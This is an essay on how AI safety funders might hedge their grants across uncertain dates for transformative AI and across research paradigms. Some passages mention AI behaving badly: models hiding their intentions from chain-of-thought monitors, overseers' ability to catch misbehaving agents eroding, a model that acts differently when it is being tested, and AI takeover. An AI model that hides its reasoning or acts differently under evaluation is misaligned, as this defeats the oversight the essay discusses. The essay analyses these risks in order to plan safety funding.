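Google DeepMind's team could test its prediction about autoencoders, but nobody can check a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 until about then, when it will be too late to spend the money differently. Funders therefore have to decide beforehand how to balance the risks of preparing too early and too late.

### Too early or too late

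Suppose a funder expects transformative AI in 2028 but it arrives in 2040. The projects rushed through in 2027 will probably have dealt with systems that nobody uses any more. The doctoral programmes and institutes that would have matured by 2040 won't exist, because the funder spent the money on the rushed projects instead.

A wrong date also hurts the funder's reputation. Toby Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that a forecaster may mean a named year as the middle of a wide range, but most people think they can complain from that year on if the prediction hasn't come true. He expects some complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. Officials who dismiss the warnings as nonsense in 2028 will be harder to persuade in 2035.

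Preparing too late is usually worse than preparing too early. Early preparation may waste some time and money, but if AI that nobody can control arrives before anyone has prepared, the loss could be permanent. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord equates a 1 per cent chance of human extinction with roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than died in the Second World War, before counting future generations.

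That is a strong reason to prepare, but "better safe than sorry" can justify any amount of spending. In 1958 the nuclear aeroplane's supporters could have argued that an unnecessary bomber would cost a billion dollars, but not having one when the Soviets did might mean losing a war. That argument leaves out how likely the danger was and how much a bomber would have reduced it.

If $1 billion would remove a thousandth of a 1 per cent extinction risk, it would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, which is a bargain. If it would remove only a millionth of that risk, it would save 80 expected lives at $12.5 million each, and ordinary public health spending would do far more good. The disaster is equally large in both cases, and funders rarely know which case they are in.

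Critics call it Pascalian to act on tiny chances of enormous outcomes, after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replies that people vote, fight in wars and campaign for policies that might prevent nuclear war, and nobody calls them Pascalian. He is right that a small probability isn't an objection in itself, but it becomes a problem when nobody can estimate it to within a factor of a thousand.

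The traveller's choice also differs from a funder's because money a funder spends preparing for 2028 isn't available for 2040, and AI that arrives in 2040 could cause a disaster too. The asymmetry between early and late errors is a good reason for governments to spend more in total, but it gives much less guidance to a funder who must divide a fixed budget between two possible disasters.

### Which dates deserve more than their share?

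Funders have some reason to spend extra on preparing for AI that arrives early. Few people are preparing for that case, so each grant makes up more of the total effort. It is also easier to plan for, since AI that arrives in 2028 will probably come from companies and techniques that researchers can already study. Early arrival is probably more dangerous too, because there is less time to prepare, so there is more risk to reduce.

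It is also easier to switch from preparing for early AI to preparing for late AI than the reverse. Suppose 100 researchers think AI will arrive at the start of either 2030 or 2040, with even odds. If they all spend the next three years preparing for 2030 and nothing happens, they will have used 300 researcher-years and still have 1,000 left to prepare for 2040. If they start with the late case and learn in 2029 that AI will arrive in 2030, they will have at most a year left to prepare.

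Concentrating on the earliest date works only if the tasks for later dates can wait. A doctorate takes several years however much money is available, and founding a field of research takes longer. If the first two predicted dates were 2030 and 2033, only three years would remain after the first prediction failed, which is too little time to train new researchers. Concentrating on the earliest date therefore most harms preparations for the dates just after it.

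Later dates also leave time for resources to grow. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the philanthropic money for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. Many people in AI safety are also young and will have more influence in ten years. But governments will probably be spending more by then, so each philanthropic dollar may have less effect.

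Some hasty actions do lasting harm. Building powerful AI first, in the hope of building it more carefully than others would, makes sense only to someone who is nearly sure that it is coming soon anyway. If that belief is wrong, the builder has brought the danger closer.

### Is the field hedging or betting?

Ord argues that everyone's forecast should be about as broad as his own, which has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. Well-informed people disagree about the timing, so anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that those outside it are almost certainly wrong.

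The forecasters best known for predicting early dates also have broad distributions. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave it only a 27 per cent chance of arriving by then. He gave 28 per cent to the current American presidential term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after and 24 per cent to everything later. By his estimates, an official who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had about a two in three chance of being wrong.

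Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify because the world is least prepared for it, from betting on it, which means acting as if it were certain. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. He believes the people already working on AI safety hedge strongly and may have begun to bet, because they hear many more calls for work that produces results very soon than for work that takes a decade. Such calls are weak evidence of how money is spent, and Ord admits he isn't sure, since nobody can easily see the whole portfolio.

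He wants people to specialise, so that someone is working on every plausible date but no individual has to cover them all. In the interview with Wiblin, he estimates that the chance of AI arriving first reduces the value of a five-year project by 20 to 50 per cent. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative is still well ahead after that reduction. He suspects that people avoid long projects partly because they imagine feeling like a "chump" if AI overtakes them, though that feeling wouldn't mean they had decided badly.

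The lower figure is the discount Ord applied to a book, using his own timeline. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a five-year project begun in early 2026 had less than a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time. Ord gave the interview in July, before the mathematical results of the autumn and the AI Futures Project's move to earlier dates, so a discount towards the upper end of his range now looks safer. But even a 50 per cent discount rules out only long projects that were less than twice as good as the alternative. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should keep it about half the time.

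### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Taylor and MacAskill compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They left aside how likely each date is and asked how much good a given effort would do if it came true. For work against an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, they multiply two quantities:

```
value of the work = cut in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
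```

Taylor and MacAskill think people had neglected the second factor. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or a pandemic ruins the future anyway. Each estimated the factor as a product of four probabilities. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
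| No other catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They avoid serious mistakes in developing and combining their values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Of the arrival dates they consider for advanced AI, Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 highest. They think a very early and sudden arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power, while a late one makes it more likely that China leads, which they consider worse for the future. By their published figures, the future is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, by a factor of 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. A funder who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035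 should therefore focus on a 2027 arrival only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now probably meet that condition, because skilled people will be scarce if AI comes soon. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well and quickly. They may also be able to hire many controlled AI researchers later, if progress is slow enough. Forethought therefore advises funders to aim closer to 2035. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively favours 2045.

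The four probabilities for 2045 in Taylor's column multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 she gives, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 times to 1.75 times.

A more serious weakness is that much of the difference between dates comes from the last two rows, which are the hardest to estimate. If Taylor had put the last probability for 2035 at 42 per cent instead of 55, that date would have had no advantage over 2027. She called her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure of his. They acknowledge that on another day they might have rated 2027 highest.

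Some funders should ignore the second factor. A funder who mainly wants people now alive to survive would consider a takeover in 2027 about as bad as one in 2035, whatever the politics afterwards, so only the reduction in risk would matter to them.

The advice to funders has also become dated since January, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now just over one year away. A grant that takes six months to arrange and another six to turn into staff can have almost no effect by then, even though Kokotajlo's group now thinks that date is much more likely. Funding for existing teams can still have an effect quickly. The limit Taylor and MacAskill had in mind, tens of billions, is also more than ten times what philanthropists are giving in 2026.

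### How fast should a funder spend?

A funder who has settled on a view about dates still has to choose how much to spend this year and how much to invest for later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of that choice. One funder controls all the money and divides it between research and influence over the companies building AI. Whatever the funder doesn't spend earns interest. In a simplified form:

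```
change in money     = interest − spending
change in research  = (yearly spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research
chance of success   = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (preparedness − threshold)))
```

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling the research budget produces only 23 per cent more research that year. Research goes out of date slowly, while influence loses half its value in under three years. Preparedness combines the two. The last line gives an S-shaped curve, so early progress hardly helps, later progress helps a lot, and then the gains level off. The computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates at which AGI might arrive.

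The table shows the best share of the money to spend each year in the 2020s for three median dates. Their text varies by a few points on the hard cases.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

The earlier AGI is expected, the faster a funder should spend. A harder problem is a reason to spend even faster if AGI is close, because the funder has to rush to reach the point where progress rises steeply with spending. If AGI is far off, a harder problem is a reason to wait, because small sums achieve little now and it is better to save until there is enough money to reach that point.

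In 2022 the community spent at most 3 per cent a year. Cook and Corlouer calculated that their best spending schedules were usually 15 to 50 per cent better than continuing at about that rate, although another version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives the gain as 5 to 35 per cent.

These rates were worked out for the 2022 fund and have little bearing on today's funders. Cook said he had spent at least five minutes on each of the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs, "sometimes no more". The authors estimated the whole effective altruism movement's wealth at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. They also assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety, and philanthropists are giving nearly half that in 2026 alone.

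The model's structure also has problems. The authors say the biggest is that it largely ignores research that other people pay for. It also treats all funders as one, so it can't show one funder cutting its budget because another has raised theirs. The model includes an optional "fire alarm", a sign that AGI is a known, short time away, and six months' warning improved the results by 36 per cent. But that calculation apparently gives different answers depending on whether the user counts money in dollars or millions, and the main results leave the alarm out.

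In late November 2022 Cook added a version that treats nearly every input as uncertain. The best constant spending rate fell to between 4 and 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best was about 8 per cent until then and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are lower than most in the table, but still higher than the rate at which funders were spending.

Keeping back most of the money until the date becomes clear is an inefficient way to hedge, and this holds even though the inputs are outdated. If each year's research grows with that year's spending to the power 0.3, a funder who spends 1 unit a year for ten years gets 10 units of research, ignoring any that goes out of date. A funder who waits and spends all 10 in the final year gets 10^0.3, or about 2. The exponent is a guess, but rushing almost certainly carries some penalty, because new teams take time to hire and learn.

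### What does certainty cost?

Cook (2022) used the same model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to calculate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken AGI forecast and changing its spending schedule to match. He compared two forecasts, with median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039.

According to Cook's summary, someone who goes from being nearly certain of the later date to being nearly certain of the earlier one raises the chance of success by 40 per cent in relative terms, for example from 10 per cent to 14. The opposite correction raises it by 20 per cent. In the results, however, Cook reports larger gains for people who were wrongly sure of the early date, so the work doesn't settle which kind of false certainty does more harm.

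Cook also found that a funder gains almost nothing by revising the schedule if their confidence in one view changes by less than ten percentage points or moves between 40 and 60 per cent. If this is right, a funder who already spreads the money needn't react to every new forecast, while one who is nearly certain has a lot to gain from checking. Cook was less confident in these results than in the spending rates, and the comparison leaves out the possibility that both views are wrong.

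### Dividing a budget between dates

A much smaller model shows why modest errors matter so little. Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between three periods in which transformative AI might arrive: before 2030, from 2030 to 2037, and later. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money for a period adds the same amount of good. The funder wants to maximise:

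```
p1·k1·ln(x1) + p2·k2·ln(x2) + p3·k3·ln(x3)      where x1 + x2 + x3 = 100
```

Here p is the probability of a period, k is the leverage of work aimed at it and x is the money it gets. The last dollar spent on a period brings a benefit of p × k / x. Moving money to periods where this figure is higher does more good until the figures are equal, which happens when each period's share of the money is proportional to p × k. The inputs in this table are invented.

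| Period | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.450 | 42% |
| 2030–2037 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.450 | 42% |
| 2038 or later | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 16% |

The early period gets as much money as the middle one, although it is less likely. This allocation is a hedge in Ord's sense because the early period's share is higher than its probability but leaves more than half the money for other dates.

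The next table changes one set of inputs at a time. The row for Ord uses his range and median to assign the three periods probabilities of roughly 10, 40 and 50 per cent. The last row bases leverage on Taylor's values for the future (0.77, 1 and 0.57) and assumes that money cuts takeover risk equally at every date.

| Inputs | Before 2030 | 2030–2037 | 2038 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 42% | 42% | 16% |
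| Equal leverage everywhere | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Early leverage of 3 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Ord's probabilities | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| Taylor's values | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The best shares change a good deal with the assumptions, but using slightly wrong ones wastes little money. If the funder divides the money 42, 42 and 16 per cent when the true probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the result is as good as $97 million divided ideally, so the mistake costs $3 million. The same division costs $6 million if early leverage was really 3, and $19 million if Ord's probabilities were right. Putting nearly all the money on one period wastes far more. If the starting case is true, putting 90 per cent on the early period and 5 per cent on each of the others wastes $53 million, and putting 90 per cent on the late period wastes $78 million.

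The best split between periods depends more on how quickly good projects run out than on most of the other inputs. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 in place of the logarithm, the late period's share falls only from 16 to 11 per cent. With an exponent of 0.8, where returns hardly diminish, the late period's share falls below 1 per cent and the other two periods split the rest. A funder who sees plenty of equally good projects for one date should concentrate on that date much more than a funder who has already funded the best few.

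Investment returns, however, don't change the split between early and late spending when the benefit of spending is logarithmic. If the money saved for the late period doubles before anyone spends it, the benefit rises by a fixed amount regardless of how much was saved, so funders have no reason to save more or less.

The largest omission is the rest of the field's spending. Suppose it totals $900 million, divided 60, 30 and 10 per cent between the early, middle and late periods. On the starting inputs, the early period already has more than its share of the combined $1 billion, so the funder should put nothing into it, $61 million into the middle period and $39 million into the late one. If the split were 20, 40 and 40 per cent instead, the funder should put the whole $100 million into the early period.

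Whether to fund more urgent work depends heavily on what the field is already doing, which Ord couldn't see. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests measuring how the safety community's effort is spread across timelines. Funders could start by recording the year by which they expect each grant to have its effect.

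## How should AI safety funders hedge against being wrong about what kind of AI?

A funder can divide money among the periods when transformative AI might arrive, but nobody can list every kind of system that might arrive, so funders have to choose among approaches without knowing which will fit. The US Air Force had a similar problem with weapons in the 1950s. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised it, worked out when it makes sense to pay for several rival designs at once.

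### Backing several designs at once

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argued for running rival projects in the early, cheap stages of development and choosing between them later. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop, and a 60 per cent chance of being a poor one, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes and any is good, it develops a good one.

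| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

The second prototype is useful when the first design is poor and the second is good, which happens 24 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4). In those cases it saves $50 million and 30 months. The average saving is therefore $12 million and 7.2 months, and the second prototype costs $10 million, so building two is cheaper and faster on average than building one.

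Scherer added the strategy in the last row, which Nelson hadn't considered. The Air Force builds one prototype, drops it if the design is poor and tries another. This is the cheapest and slowest strategy, and it beats building several prototypes at once if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. A safety funder who expects transformative AI soon should therefore fund more approaches at the same time than one who expects it in 2045.

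The best-known real case is the atomic bomb. In 1942 American officials supported five ways of making the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. According to Scherer, officials changed their ranking of the methods several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but engineers couldn't get them to work, and officials cancelled the plant eleven months later.

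### When parallel research is a waste

Nelson thought parallel work made most sense when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. In the fighter example, where each month of delay costs $1 million, the second prototype brings an average benefit of $19.2 million. If a prototype cost $25 million instead of $10 million, the Air Force should build only one at a time.

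The advice also depends on early work being able to reduce uncertainty substantially, according to RAND's description of the memorandum. Some safety research meets this condition. For example, Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders used fewer than 9,000 prompts and changed the team's mind. A mathematical theory of ideal agents can't be tested this way, because the systems it describes don't exist yet. So Nelson's argument is weakest for the agendas furthest from today's AI. Funders can still back those agendas as a hedge. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) lists hedging as a separate reason for parallel work, alongside better information and keeping options open.

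Each agenda may also need a minimum amount of money to have a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a funder has $12 million, and an agenda has a 30 per cent chance of success with at least $6 million and a 5 per cent chance with less. Funding two agendas at $6 million each gives a 51 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, while funding three at $4 million each gives a 14 per cent chance. A funder in this position should fund fewer agendas at the level they need, or find others to share the cost.

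### Many projects, one bet

Scherer assumes in his calculations that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but he warns that this may not hold when one organisation runs all the attempts and favours certain technical approaches. The nuclear aeroplane had two rival engines, but both needed a heavy shield, and missiles made both unnecessary.

Suppose a funder supports ten safety projects that all assume advanced AI will be a language model, and this assumption has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each project independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project then has an 18 per cent chance overall. A funder who treated the projects as independent would calculate an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. The actual chance is 58 per cent, and adding more projects that rely on the same assumption cannot raise it above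 60 per cent.

An eleventh such project adds half a percentage point. A project that is useless if the assumption is right, but has a 5 per cent chance of success if it is wrong, adds two points, so it is four times as valuable to this funder. A reviewer who scored proposals one at a time would still rank it far below the other projects, because its overall chance of success is 2 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for each of them.

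### What today's agendas assume

The table groups some current agendas by the assumption each depends on most. The staff numbers are rough estimates from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by Arb Research, the firm that scored the science-fiction writers' predictions. "Weights" are the internal numbers that make up a model.

| Main assumption | Agendas | What would undo them | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
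| Advanced AI will be a language model | Iterative alignment (correcting models' behaviour through training) | Another kind of system overtakes language models | Over 500 |
| Models reason in readable text | Chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble) | Models reason in a form people can't follow, or learn to hide their intentions | 10–100 |
| Researchers can look inside models | Reverse engineering of networks | Companies keep their best models closed, or new designs work differently inside | 100–200 |
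| Companies will take the precautions | Control | A company skips them | 5–50 |
| Companies will take the precautions | Safeguards (filters and monitors around a model) | A company skips them, or publishes the weights so that anyone can remove them | Over 100 |
| None of these | Guaranteed-safe AI (systems whose outputs come with a proof that they meet a specification) | Nobody can write the specification for a real task | 10–100 |
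| None of these | Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment) | Nobody connects the theory to a real system in time | 3 |

Most agendas depend on several assumptions. Controlling a possibly misaligned model by reading its reasoning works only if the model is a language model, its reasoning is honest and readable, and the company's managers act on what the monitors find. If each of these independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent.

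Arb Research describes the thinking behind iterative alignment as a list of hopes, including that language models "might scale to AGI" and that relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Most researchers who work this way would probably accept the first of these hopes and dispute the rest.

AI safety researchers are already divided over access to the most advanced models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher David Krueger says that many people feel they have to join a company to work on these models, and that work done without access seems less relevant. According to the article, access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

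The assumption about companies is weakest where developers publish their models' weights. Arb Research found that Chinese companies often make little attempt at safety and release the weights as soon as training ends. Work on control doesn't help with a model that anyone can download and run without the controls.

### Two agendas that fit, or one that doesn't?

Suppose a funder can afford two of three research agendas and wants at least one to succeed. Today's AI paradigm lasts with probability p. If it lasts, A and B each have a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of each other, and C has a 5 per cent chance. If it changes, A and B have no chance and C has a 30 per cent chance.

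```
A and B:   p × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7)                      = 0.51p
A and C:   p × (1 − 0.7 × 0.95) + (1 − p) × 0.30    = 0.30 + 0.035p
```

The two pairs are equally likely to succeed when 0.475p = 0.30, so A and C are the better pair if p is below about 63 per cent. If p is 60 per cent, B has an 18 per cent chance of success overall and C has 15 per cent, but C is still the better partner for A because it can succeed in cases where A can't.

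If p is 90 per cent, A and B succeed 46 per cent of the time and A and C only 33 per cent, so hedging is a serious mistake. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Back C if p is below |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| C has a 10% chance, not 30%, if the paradigm changes | 36% |
| The funder could start C after the change and keep half its chance | 46% |
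| A and B each have a 60% chance if the paradigm lasts | 58% |
| A and B each have a 10% chance if the paradigm lasts | 87% |
| A success is worth twice as much if the paradigm changes | 77% |
| Other funders already support ten agendas like A, and this funder is choosing one more | 98% |
| Two agendas have to succeed together to do any good | Never |

Diversifying is usually a mistake when C is a poor answer to the other paradigm as well, because work isn't a hedge merely by being different from everyone else's. It is also a mistake when the funder will have time to start C later, or when A and B need each other. For example, a method for detecting bad behaviour may need a method for stopping it.

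C is more attractive if a change of paradigm would make AI more dangerous, and Forethought gives a reason to expect that it would. Today's systems learn first from human writing, so they already understand human values when developers train them to act on those values. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games would be much harder to teach human values.

The seventh row describes the current field better than the other rows do. Once ten agendas like A have funding, an eleventh adds little, even if the funder is almost sure that the paradigm will last. But the row understates the eleventh agenda's value because it treats success as all or nothing, and the eleventh may improve on the first ten.

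### How likely is the paradigm to last?

The chance that today's paradigm lasts until transformative AI arrives depends on the arrival date. Suppose it is 95 per cent for arrival before 2030, 65 per cent for 2030–2037 and 30 per cent for later dates. (These figures are invented.) With the date probabilities in the previous section's starting case, the overall chance, p, is 65 per cent, just above the threshold of 63 per cent. With Toby Ord's broader timeline, p is 51 per cent. Two funders who used these different timelines would therefore choose different partners for A, even if they agreed about everything else.

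Recent progress is evidence that the current paradigm will last, since language models produced the recent leaps in mathematics and programming. Rival designs were behind at the end of 2025. Arb Research mentions ByteDance's work on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once rather than writing it word by word, as impressive research in a lagging paradigm.

But parts of the paradigm can change while the whole seems to last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that because models were "thinking" in human language, people had a unique opportunity to read their reasoning for signs that they intended to misbehave. It warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked companies to consider how their design decisions would affect it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026)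 covered the leading models that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested before release. It reported that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Those properties cover more than readable reasoning, so this doesn't show that chain-of-thought monitoring has failed. It does show that an agenda can lose its basis within a year and a half without anyone inventing a successor to language models. A funder who asks only whether language models will last will probably underestimate the risk of the narrower bets.

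### Where the effort goes

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and their subjects changed.

| Subject | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models (mostly interpretability) | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Attacking, defending and restricting models | 18% | 60% |
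| Agent foundations (theory of ideal agents) | 17.6% | 0.6% |

The 2020 shares come from only about 35 papers, so they are unreliable. The percentages imply roughly six papers on agent foundations in 2020 and eight in 2025. So hardly anyone abandoned the theory, but nearly all the growth was in other areas. Conference papers also miss much of this work, since theorists often publish on internet forums, and Transformer reports that researchers who expect AGI soon are reluctant to spend time on papers.

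Safety research grew as AI research shifted toward generative models. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a wider definition of safety and a smaller group of conferences, counts about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Over the same period, work on generative AI grew from about 15 per cent of all papers at those conferences to about 50 per cent.

Arb Research's estimates of staff numbers show a similar imbalance. The agendas that don't depend on language models, readable reasoning, access or cooperative companies together have between a few dozen and just under 200 people, and guaranteed-safe AI accounts for more than half of the upper figure. Iterative alignment alone has over 500. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda, but a more careful count probably wouldn't reverse the imbalance.

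Silva and Oduro examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race and none makes it central. Their explanation, which traces the field's priorities to eugenics, is much more contestable than their count. But the count suggests that most of the field shares another assumption, about which harms matter. If that assumption is wrong, the field is making a paradigm error about what is needed, as the nuclear aeroplane's sponsors did.

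### Concentrate or spread?

There is a good case for working mostly on existing systems. Researchers can run experiments on them and learn within months that an idea is wrong, whereas MIRI's theorists had to wait for outsiders' opinions. If transformative AI comes in the next few years, it will almost certainly be a descendant of today's models. Even if the paradigm changes, the successor might still be a large neural network trained on data. Much of today's work would then remain usable, so A and B would have some chance of success instead of none. If each kept a 10 per cent chance after a change, the threshold for backing C would fall to about 51 per cent.

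The case for spreading the money rests on who else is paying. Most of the industry funds iterative alignment because companies need models that customers like, so a philanthropist who funds it too is largely duplicating their work. Companies have little commercial reason to fund work on systems they aren't building. Arb Research lists one agenda, with at most ten people, based on the premise that later AI may run on something other than today's networks, and that current methods for reading and steering models would then stop working. Doubling such a group would cost a funder the size of Coefficient Giving very little.

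Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different decisions. The field as a whole should probably keep most of its people on language models, while a philanthropist choosing where the next few million dollars go should favour neglected agendas that have a plausible account of how they would help. How strongly to favour them depends mainly on how many good agendas there are to fund. If the best available C has a 2 per cent chance of success in a changed world instead of 30, the threshold in the original example falls to about 10 per cent, and the funder should go back to B.

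### Work that keeps its value

Some projects would help whichever kind of system arrives. Suppose the example also includes agenda D, which has a 20 per cent chance of success whether or not the paradigm lasts. B and C each do better than D in their best cases. But A and D are the best pair whenever p is between about 55 and 74 per cent, and a funder who thinks the paradigm will "probably" last is likely to put p in that range. Below 55 per cent, the best pair is C and D. If D's chance of success were 15 per cent, it would never be the best partner for A.

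Training researchers is the most obvious candidate for D. Forethought points out that work aimed at AI arriving early builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did something like this when they moved away from sparse autoencoders and took their skills with them. However, students learn what their supervisors work on, so if nearly all the supervisors study language models, the funder needs to pay for some teachers with other interests. Training is also slow, so it is a weak hedge against a change of paradigm in the next two years.

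Testing methods last longer than individual tests. FrontierMath was nearly exhausted as a test within a year, but holding back unfamiliar test cases and comparing a new method with a simple one would apply to any system. Tests that look only at what a system does need neither readable reasoning nor access to the system's internals, and Arb Research's website lists 34 papers from 2025 on measuring what models can do. These behavioural tests, however, assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which was already untrue of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

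Institutions can supply the evidence that the other bets need. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published an account of how oversight might erode. Seven months later, after checking the models it was testing, it reported that much of the erosion was under way. Every funder of chain-of-thought monitoring can use that result. An institution with access to unreleased models and no stake in a particular agenda is also likely to notice a paradigm change early, which makes it less risky for everyone else to wait before backing C.

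It is easy to claim that a project is generally useful, and hard to disprove the claim. After the nuclear aeroplane failed, the Atomic Energy Commission defended the project by pointing to its by-products. Before funding a project, a funder can ask the applicant who would use the results if something else replaced language models, and treat the project as general only if the applicant can name those users.

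## Can today's AI safety funding be redirected if it proves mistaken?

A funder can ask the right questions before making a grant and still be wrong, and then has to withdraw money from people who rely on it. This is easier in one way than ending a programme like the nuclear aeroplane, because a grant ends unless someone renews it. But grants have grown enormously in two years, and grantmakers now spend less time investigating each one.

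### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving expects its yearly commitments to AI safety to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. This growth was still uncertain in March, when Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year because founding new organisations takes so much staff time.

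The other large philanthropic funders are much smaller. The 2026 figures in the table are plans or rough estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | About 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors | Over $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
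| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

Each person working on the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme would have to allocate about $125 million this year, compared with about $14 million per person at Coefficient Giving. Even at Coefficient Giving, staff time is the main limit on growth. A new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when a post stays empty, the money usually goes unspent.

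An occasional grantmaker for another fund disputed that explanation, saying he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million. Coefficient Giving answered that some grantees had only recently found uses for more money, and that it couldn't investigate every such claim every few months. That is a fair answer, but it also implies that the funder has little time to check whether a grantee should get less.

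To save time, Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

The money is fairly well spread across timelines and approaches, at least in outline. Berger describes the AI grants as a diversified set of bets that don't rely on a single theory of how to make AI go well. Most of the AI teams cover one theme each and hedge across timelines, while a team that Claire Zabel started in 2025 plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. But we can't tell from the number of teams how much money goes to each case.

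### Why the hurry?

Shorter timelines are one reason for the speed. Berger spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and was at first sceptical of its AI work. Each year he half expected AI progress to slow, but it didn't. By March he regarded continued fast progress as the default, though he noted that such expectations can also drive bubbles.

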